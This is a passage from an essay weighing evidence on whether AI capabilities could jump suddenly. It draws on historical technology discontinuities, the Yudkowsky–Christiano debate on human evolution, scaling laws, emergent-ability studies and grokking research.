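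*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried short messages in hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. The list also includes an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge in New York and a superconductor. It leaves out penicillin, which caused no jump in US syphilis deaths, and the printing press, because the data on book prices and production were too uncertain to show a clear jump. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than 10 years.

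AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the 32 percent is not a base rate. The group calls it a loose upper bound. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought. They occurred about once per thousand years in an average trend but accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

The results also depend on how the researchers extended the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

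Jumps were much more common for some kinds of measure than for others:

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

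A feature here is something desirable that is not the product's main purpose. For example, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high in the First World War, when the previous record AI Impacts found was about 1 mile. Its builders wanted to frighten Parisians from a distance and probably didn't care about altitude for its own sake. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

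The six performance trends may be the best comparison for AI, because developers care a great deal about how useful their systems are overall. None of the six had a jump of more than a century. But if every trend had the same 39 percent chance of such a jump, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in six trends, so the evidence that performance is less prone to jumps is only suggestive.

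Some of the jumps also had gradual causes. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the best ocean liners, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes gained speed and range over the next 16 years. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because planes could now fly far enough, though neither their range nor their speed had jumped. Grace thinks the jump from intercontinental missiles was similar, and that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted it.

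This is a good model for some versions of the missing-component argument. An AI system might improve for years at skills that are of little use until another skill is good enough. But it also suggests that people who measured those skills separately could see a jump coming.

### A count of 50 technologies

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to estimate the base rate of jumps by judging 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The accompanying post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, reports that 19 technologies had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Sempere called 12 of the actual or possible jumps "big," which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. That rate is lower than AI Impacts' 32 percent, but Wikipedia's editors had presumably not selected the technologies for jumps. It is also much higher than the "extremely low" base rate described on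 AI Impacts' page on AGI.

Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. He guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, which would be 8 percent of the 50 technologies. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same proportion of all 12 met the standard, the rate would be about 10 percent.

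Another critic doubted that some of the 12 were relevant to AI. Petroleum use rose sharply in the 19th century, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and does not mean people suddenly became much better at heating or lighting their homes. Powered flight went from zero to something, a kind of change AI Impacts excludes. The type of transistor that later made modern chips possible was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and when it appeared, the number of computations a dollar could buy kept rising at about the same rate.

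One commenter thought the exercise missed the point because steady progress in one place can be a shock somewhere else. European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival was still a shock to the Aztecs. The objection matters for how people prepare for AI, since most don't follow its progress closely, but it doesn't affect whether the technology itself can jump.

### The chance of a jump at a particular time

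The 24 percent is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. The missing-component argument predicts a jump at a particular point, when AI becomes about as general as a human. If the 24 percent is spread evenly over a century, the chance for any given decade is

$$1-(1-0.24)^{1/10} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percent.

Sempere's own figures give a range around this. Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. (This leaves out printing, whose jump came in 1450.) From this he estimated that such a technology has about a 1 percent chance of its jump each year. If only 10 percent of technologies ever have a large, robust jump, the chance for a given decade is about 1 percent. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to 30 percent overall and 2 percent a year, which gives 5.5 percent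 for the first decade. He said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

The assumption that jumps are spread evenly over time is questionable. If jumps come from research, a decade with more research should have more of them. If half of all the research that will ever go into a field takes place in one decade, and the overall chance of a jump is still 24 percent, the chance of a jump in that decade is about 13 percent. But researchers may have found the easiest big improvements earlier, which would lower the chance.

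Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in a field that moves fast. In the 2020 discussion of Sempere's count, one participant imagined a secret US AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It might cost about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. AI developers were then increasing their computing power so quickly that spending 10,000 times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump, though its effects could be enormous.

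### Why large fields should jump less

Shah and colleagues argue that the base rate for AI should be lower than for most technologies because companies spend billions of dollars a year on it and employ thousands of researchers. In a field this large, people divide the work into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually has a limited effect on the whole.

Sometimes the solutions to these problems depend on each other. If a job has five steps that each take an hour, and AI makes one of them instant, the job still takes four hours, so output rises by only 25 percent. In other cases, one solution substitutes for another, and total progress is the sum of many contributions. If 100 independent lines of research contribute equally on average, and each varies by as much as its average contribution, the total varies by only 10 percent. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements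 first, so large insights become harder to find as the field matures.

The first part of this argument can also work the other way. Suppose four of the steps take a minute each and the fifth takes an hour. Making the fifth step instantaneous cuts the job from 64 minutes to 4, a 16-fold improvement. Someone who believes in a missing component thinks AI is in this position. Normally, though, researchers would notice the slow step and gradually shorten it. A sudden 16-fold gain requires that they make no progress on that step and then eliminate the delay all at once.

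The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. AI Impacts found fewer jumps in performance trends, which people had presumably worked hard to improve, than in product features. But if dividing a field into many problems made progress smoother, broad fields should have fewer jumps than narrow ones. When Sempere divided the 50 technologies into broad and narrow fields, he found big jumps in 24 percent of each group, and more medium-sized jumps in the broad fields. He pointed out that a broad field offers more opportunities for a breakthrough, even if each one matters less to the whole field. Grace similarly notes that trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy, although one might expect them to depend on fewer parts. Sempere's sample had only 12 big jumps, however, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference between broad and narrow fields.

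Shah and colleagues accept that their argument might fail if the whole field's basic approach changes enough. The old problems might stop mattering, and progress on the new ones might move at a completely different speed. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A thousand years of improvements to chemical explosives did not limit what nuclear fission could do. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, also surprised researchers. Physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 an unexpected kind of material superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related one did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

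A new paradigm might also start slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but that nobody can rule them out, and it calls the evidence highly limited. It also says that some new algorithms help much more at large scale than in small experiments, and that developers have to adapt new methods to existing hardware and software. If AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough, putting that breakthrough to use could take many years. Any jump in ability could therefore come well after the discovery behind it, though the delay may be shorter if the new method suits the hardware that companies already own.

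### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is better evidence about intelligence than ships or bridges. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Natural selection can't have added many genes in that time. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing even a tenth as advanced.

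In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commented transcript of part of their debate, Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that there must be a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain that makes it able to learn far more. Early humans survived by making hand axes, carrying water and outwitting each other. None of them needed nuclear physics, but the brains that could do those things could also learn it. In his words, one can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side."

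Comparisons of brain size seem to fit this. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. By analogy, AI developers might enlarge their models many times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something completely different.

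The leap had intermediate stages, however. *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and spread across much of Africa, Europe and Asia without dominating them as modern humans do. Seven million years is short by evolutionary standards, but it is hundreds of thousands of generations. The example gives no obvious way to convert evolutionary time into years of AI research.

In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offers another explanation. Natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, not those that were good at science or technology. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at technology but that selection did not favor. Once such abilities began to affect survival, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, look for usefulness all the time, so they should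 find simple improvements as soon as these become possible.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to hire any salespeople. When it finally hires some, sales go from almost nothing to millions. The jump happens only because the company neglected sales for so long, which a company that cared about profit would not have done.

AI Impacts similarly argues that it is not clear humans were so far ahead of earlier hominids at what natural selection actually favored, which was the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It infers that selecting for human-like success could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. Its historical study also gives Christiano some independent support, because product features jumped more often than the performance that people were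 presumably trying to improve.

### How far the human case can move a forecast

Christiano also argues that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that intelligence is special, so that AI would jump even if developers were always looking for useful improvements. Let $R$ be Christiano's explanation, and let $E$ be the human leap. If intelligence is not special, the leap could still have happened for the reason Christiano gives, so

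$$P(E\mid \text{not } S) \;\ge\; P(R\mid \text{not } S)\; P(E\mid R, \text{not } S)$$

Suppose $R$ has a prior probability of 20 percent and would have made the leap certain. Then the leap had at least a 20 percent chance even if intelligence is not special. Its probability is at most 100 percent if intelligence *is* special, so the Bayes factor is at most 5. For someone who started with a 5 percent belief that intelligence is special, the odds rise from 1:19 to at most 5:19, a probability of about 21 percent.

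The result depends heavily on the two starting probabilities:

| Prior for Christiano's explanation | Largest possible Bayes factor | A 5% belief rises to at most | A 30% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | 8% | 42% |
| 20% | 5 | 21% | 68% |
| 5% | 20 | 51% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 84% | 98% |

The bound is weaker if the explanation would have made the leap possible but not certain. If $R$ is 20 percent likely but would produce such a leap only half the time, the largest Bayes factor is 10, and the 5 percent belief can rise to about 34 percent. The prior for $R$ also must not use the human leap as evidence, or the same fact counts twice.

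Yudkowsky replies that theories invented to explain away awkward evidence often have low prior probabilities. If Christiano's explanation had a prior of 1 percent, the bound would hardly limit anything. The warning is fair, but this explanation doesn't seem that contrived. Biologists already agree that natural selection favors reproduction, not usefulness to a technological civilization. It is less certain that this difference was enough to produce such a large leap. A prior of 20 percent seems more reasonable than 1 percent, though nobody knows how to calculate it.

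A forecaster can combine this result with the base rate for technologies. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a jump in the decade when AI becomes as general as humans if intelligence is special, and a 2.7 percent chance if it is not. A forecaster who gives the special hypothesis 5 percent expects a jump with a probability of about 5 percent. Raising that hypothesis to 21 percent gives

$$0.21 \times 0.5 + 0.79 \times 0.027 \approx 0.13$$

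So the human case could more than double this forecaster's estimate without making a jump likely. The 50 percent is only an assumption, and someone who started with a 30 percent belief in the special hypothesis would end up with a much higher estimate.

Yudkowsky's other reply is that humans are evidence about the design of minds, regardless of what natural selection favored. He argues that a small change with huge effects must exist because natural selection found one. Christiano can accept this, since he also thinks there were probably simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology. They disagree about whether AI developers would leave such a change undiscovered until everything else was in place.

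Christiano expects developers to look for generality early because it is useful, and to accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky finds it "very plausibly true" that they would be less sophisticated than a human brain, but he doesn't think this would make later progress gradual. As in the overhang argument, such a system could also have skills learned from huge datasets, and its developers could quickly give it 100 times as much computing power.

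*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later forum post about Christiano's argument, points out that researchers can also overlook simple improvements. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple ones. The post gives only a 30 percent probability that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. That test seems too strict, because progress could be fairly smooth even if developers missed some of them. A long delay would matter if the missed improvement affected nearly every ability, and the history of neural networks shows that delays of decades are possible. AI now attracts far more money and researchers than it did then, which makes another delay of that length less likely.

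### Culture as the cause of the human leap

The human leap may owe more to culture than to any redesign of the brain. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that other animals learn a great deal during their lives but pass on almost none of it. Their descendants inherit genes, which change very slowly. Once humans could teach each other enough, each generation could start from what the last one had learned.

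The post roughly estimates how much faster culture accumulates information than genetic evolution does. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives into the next generation, culture would still be about 100,000 times as fast. These figures are guesses, and one adjustment to a brain may not be comparable to one generation of natural selection. But even if the estimate is 1,000 times too high, culture would still be 100 times as fast.

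On this account, brains could improve smoothly while their effects on the world changed abruptly. In an example from *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, each person who learns a skill has a 90 percent chance of passing it on correctly, so the skill is passed on an average of nine times before it is lost. At 95 percent the average is 19, and at 99 percent it is 99. Small improvements in memory, attention or language could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps.

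This gives the neuron counts another interpretation. The increases from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans might have improved individual brains by similar amounts, with only the second making culture reliable enough to accumulate. The counts alone can't distinguish this from Yudkowsky's explanation. AI Impacts considers it an open question how much of human success comes from individual ability and how much from sharing discoveries.

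The timing of technological progress is some evidence that culture drove it. People with modern anatomy lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and nearly all advanced technology is only a few centuries old. Brains can't have changed enough in those few centuries to explain it. But something about human brains must have made language and teaching possible, and chimpanzees seem to lack it. Culture can explain why human abilities grew so fast after that, but not how brains became capable of language and teaching.

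*Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers three possible reasons why chimpanzees never took that step and gives a very rough probability that each is the main one. Culture may be of little use until other mental skills are good enough (40 percent). It may be useful to a group but hard for natural selection to favor in individuals, since a speaker gains nothing without a listener and a listener has to trust the speaker (45 percent). Or the skills that culture requires may be too complex to evolve easily (15 percent). The first and third reasons suggest that AI could also improve abruptly once it had the necessary skills. The second supports Christiano's view, because AI developers can choose to build whatever is useful.

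If culture caused the human leap, AI probably doesn't have a similar one ahead of it. Individual brains did an enormous amount of learning over the course of evolution, but before culture, nearly all of it was lost when they died. AI developers waste far less computation because they put much of it into training one large model, and a new model usually gets far more than the last. If each model uses ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the new one. Reusing everything they learned would help, but far less than culture helped humans. Language models also learn from human writing, so they begin with a large part of human culture.

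*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* still considers fast progress possible if AI systems take over AI research or learn to collect their own training data. Neither would release as much unused learning as human culture did. A closer parallel to human evolution would be an AI system whose many copies learned useful things at work every day and then forgot them. A method for keeping and combining those lessons could cause a sudden improvement, especially if the copies had learned about many different subjects. How sudden it was would depend partly on how much the first version of the method preserved.

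## Experiments that train models at increasing scale

Researchers can train the same kind of network at many sizes and measure what each one can do, instead of comparing AI with ships or chimpanzees. These experiments test the second premise of the Bayesian argument, that a learner improves gradually as it gets more data and computation. They also show whether a smooth fall in prediction error can produce sudden gains in ability.

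### How prediction error falls with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this on average. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. The most widely used one is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training would remove. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to models they have trained. The computation $C$ is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, and if developers divide it well between parameters and tokens, the avoidable loss shrinks in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, ten times as much computation leaves 71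 percent of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times as much leaves 50 percent.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers arrived at these scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. They concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, which led researchers to train early language models on too little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to technical choices, including how carefully each team tuned models of different sizes.

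Other researchers had reported that scaling laws are unreliable for small models. Lourie and colleagues tested this on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, trying many combinations of training settings at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they couldn't reliably fit a law. With 64 the law was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate. The smooth curve therefore describes the best-tuned model at each size. A series of poorly tuned models could show a jump just because one happened to have good settings.

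The second premise therefore has strong support for average loss. But few people care about average loss for its own sake, and specific abilities change less regularly with scale.

### Abilities that appear above a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation. Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models.

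The example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" most relevant to a general jump is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Models trained with about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations or fewer did no better on average than random guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times that number did much better. This looks like a sudden gain across a wide range of knowledge.

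Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers suspected a missing component and were wrong. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its architecture, which reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough. The case shows how easily people can mistake a model that is too small for one that lacks a necessary part, though it doesn't show that scale will fix every weakness.

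### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model adds 4,725 and 3,618 and answers 8,353 instead of 8,343. Under exact-match scoring it gets zero, the same as a model that answers at random. Schaeffer and colleagues also used token edit distance, which counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer. If each digit is a token, this answer is one change away from being right.

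"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but when the same answers were scored by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. Exact match requires every token to be right, so a small change in the reliability of each token can cause a large change in the score, just as a small change in the reliability of each step can in a long chain of steps.

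Small tests exaggerate jumps further. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote more questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance. Their two largest models also differed 26-fold in size, and a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump if nobody has tested the sizes in between.

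An earlier researcher had identified emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and more than 92 percent of those abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence by changing how they measured performance. They trained simple networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the reconstructions with error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

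Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." The paper is more cautious and says it does not rule out emergent abilities.

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at points during their training. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some tasks, including questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks, still show discontinuities under Schaeffer's preferred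 measures.

The survey also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the total change in score by a typical change between neighboring sizes. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. The way tasks are scored therefore seems to explain many of the reported cases of emergence, but not all.

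### Predicting benchmark scores

If abilities improve smoothly, researchers should be able to predict a large model's scores from those of smaller models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They first predicted a model's loss from its training computation and data, then predicted its average error rate on 17 tasks from its loss.

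The predictions for the largest model came from experiments that used a twentieth of its computation. They were off by 0.05 percent of the true error rate for one training dataset, and by 0.14 and 2.94 percent for two others. Error rates on individual tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the prediction was off by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training data.

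The 0.05 percent figure makes the method look more reliable than it is. When Gadre and colleagues left one model out of the fit, the error rose to 10.64 percent. They had also chosen the 17 tasks because a model with only 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least 10 percentage points on each. This removes random noise, but it also removes any task on which small models show no ability, and those tasks matter most in a debate about sudden gains.

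In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected the 17. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or suddenly improved. Small differences between experiments also affected the curves. A test of common sense had an up-and-down curve in Gadre's data but a smooth one in the data of another team, which had used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Performance on most tasks was therefore hard to predict, but sudden improvement was only one of several reasons.

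A third approach predicts one ability from others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on standard tests for 77 public models from 21 families. A single underlying factor, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three factors together explained about 97 percent.

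Ruan and colleagues then used these factors to predict performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Performance followed smooth S-shaped curves. Curves fitted to weaker models, some only slightly better than chance, often predicted where stronger models would improve. Predictions based on computation alone, Owen's earlier approach, had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the four tasks held up.

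This is better evidence of predictability than rescoring old results, because the researchers committed to their predictions in advance. But the method needs a model's scores on other tests, so it works before the model is trained only if those scores can be predicted too. The single large factor could also weaken the case against a general jump. If one factor accounts for most differences between models, a new component that raised it sharply might improve nearly everything at once. However, the models in the study differed greatly in size and training, so the factor may mostly reflect how much computation and data went into each one.

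### Training the same model many times

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Training starts from random parameter values, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers with different seeds at each of several sizes. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

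At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average result and the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually. The split also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create it.

This can mislead a researcher who trains only one model at each size. In an invented example, the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive sizes. The average over many runs rises in a straight line, but a researcher with one run per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed. A repeat of the experiment could put the apparent threshold at a different size.

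One change in the addition experiment was sudden even across all the seeds. No network with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, but some with three layers handled them very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this, so the size at which an ability appears in a typical model may be much larger than the size at which it first becomes possible.

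Zhao and colleagues also found a likely reason for the broad jump on MMLU. To do well on the exam, a model needs both knowledge and the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format, and earlier research had found that learning this format drives the sudden improvement. They made 80 versions of a language model with 500 million parameters by randomly resetting its last layers, then trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they could not produce a valid answer. At 10 percent, only some had learned the format, and above 20 percent, all of them had. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned it every time at 10 percent.

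This is a real case of many skills depending on one shared piece, which in the mathematical models seemed the most promising route to a general jump. Learning to choose a letter can raise scores in 57 subjects at once. But the shared piece was trivial, and the knowledge behind the scores had built up beforehand. Testing that knowledge in another way would have shown a smaller jump.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training. They used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence the model had already seen once. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, though at different times, while some of the smaller ones never did. In the run they examined closely,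 the probability the model gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the skill in the version of the network from just before the jump by copying in the attention patterns of 16 key parts from just after it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes in the scoring, the prompt and the choice of test cases, and if someone can identify a mechanism. Baherwani's result meets two of these conditions, because the jump appears in a continuous measure and has a known cause.

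The researchers also trained transformers to predict rows of colored cells that change according to simple rules, much like Rule 110. With 512 cells in a row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention toward the relevant cells, the networks began learning almost immediately. In Bayesian terms, this bias is a better prior, and its effect was large and sudden. But the researchers had to know which cells mattered, and the gain applied to one artificial task.

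Both studies mostly support Michaud's account, in which a network learns individual skills abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. Zhao and colleagues found that the loss on general text varied only slightly and smoothly across seeds, even when the exam results split into two groups. Neither study shows unrelated skills emerging at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these are closely related features of a model's text. The evidence also comes from small models. Baherwani and colleagues tested no models above 1 billion parameters and say it is an open question whether more sophisticated abilities behave the same way.

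### Gradual change beneath grokking

Grokking, a model's delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing, is one of the clearest examples of sudden learning. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) credits its discovery to Power and colleagues. Modular addition, the standard example, works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 50 is 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer solves such problems. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their angles. One of the identities that makes this possible is

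$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

where $\omega$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. The network computes values like $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$, using several values of $\omega$, and picks the $c$ with the highest total. The cosine is greatest when $c$ equals $a+b$ on the clock.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. They found that the network first memorized the examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorized answers, and finally removed the memorized answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that accuracy on new examples became perfect only in the last phase, after the general method was in place. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), interference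 from the memorized answers had limited accuracy until then.

The experiment supports part of Ruthenis's comparison between grokking and the arrival of general intelligence, because a mechanism formed gradually before it had much visible effect. It also suggests that someone who could inspect a network's internals might get a warning. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had studied a network that had finished learning. Nobody has a comparable description of general intelligence to look for in a partly trained model.

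Researchers are still working out why training finds this method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of the whole process based on a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting values give some parts of a network a head start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) says that earlier work has identified the finished method but has not fully explained why training on this data should produce it. If this is still hard to explain for clock arithmetic, predicting the internal changes in a large language model is likely to be much harder.

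### Whether a smooth measure helps in practice

Someone who transfers money needs every digit of the account number to be right, so exact match is the natural measure for them. An improvement from 1 percent to 80 percent on that measure is a real change, even if accuracy on each digit rose smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends partly on what a score means for actual mastery of a task. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists do not think Schaeffer's work fully dispels the idea of emergence.

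This reply is correct that a jump in usefulness can matter a great deal whatever its cause. Whether the jump was predictable depends on when someone identified the smooth measure. A developer who already knows that exact match depends on accuracy per digit can forecast exact match by tracking accuracy per digit. If researchers find the smooth measure only after the jump, it may explain what happened, but they could not have used it to predict the jump.

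Wei and colleagues had already run into this problem. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Ruan and colleagues made better predictions for four tasks, though other researchers had already identified those tasks and seen some models succeed at them. It is harder to predict an ability that no model has shown and nobody has thought to test.

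### Experiments that change the architecture

Nearly all of these experiments vary the size, data or training of one basic architecture, the transformer. They are good evidence about what happens when developers provide more of the same inputs, but much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a new component. This is because a scaling law's constants describe a particular way of building and training a model, and the law doesn't limit how much a different design could change them.

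Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. If this holds generally, a new component that works by improving text prediction would have to lower the loss to change what the model can do, and developers could watch for that drop. But the finding doesn't limit how far or how fast the loss could fall, and it doesn't cover changes made after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that such changes often lead to large differences between models that used similar amounts of computation.

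The few direct comparisons of architectures show gains that depend on the task. Baherwani and colleagues tested MLP-Mixer, an older design that replaces attention with a fixed pattern for combining positions. With this one component changed, the model learned one artificial task about ten times faster than a transformer, but it did worse on the colored cells.

The value of a component can also depend on scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, and found that one arrangement becomes better as models grow. Wei and colleagues found that asking a LaMDA model to write out its reasoning before answering math problems helped only once the model had roughly 100 billion parameters, so a developer who had tested the technique only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

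## What happened to frontier AI systems when components were added

Developers have added several major components to language models since 2017. If one component could make narrow competence broad, some of these additions might have caused jumps on broad measures of ability. Their history also shows whether a new component brings its full benefit at once or only as developers give it more computing power.

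### The transformer

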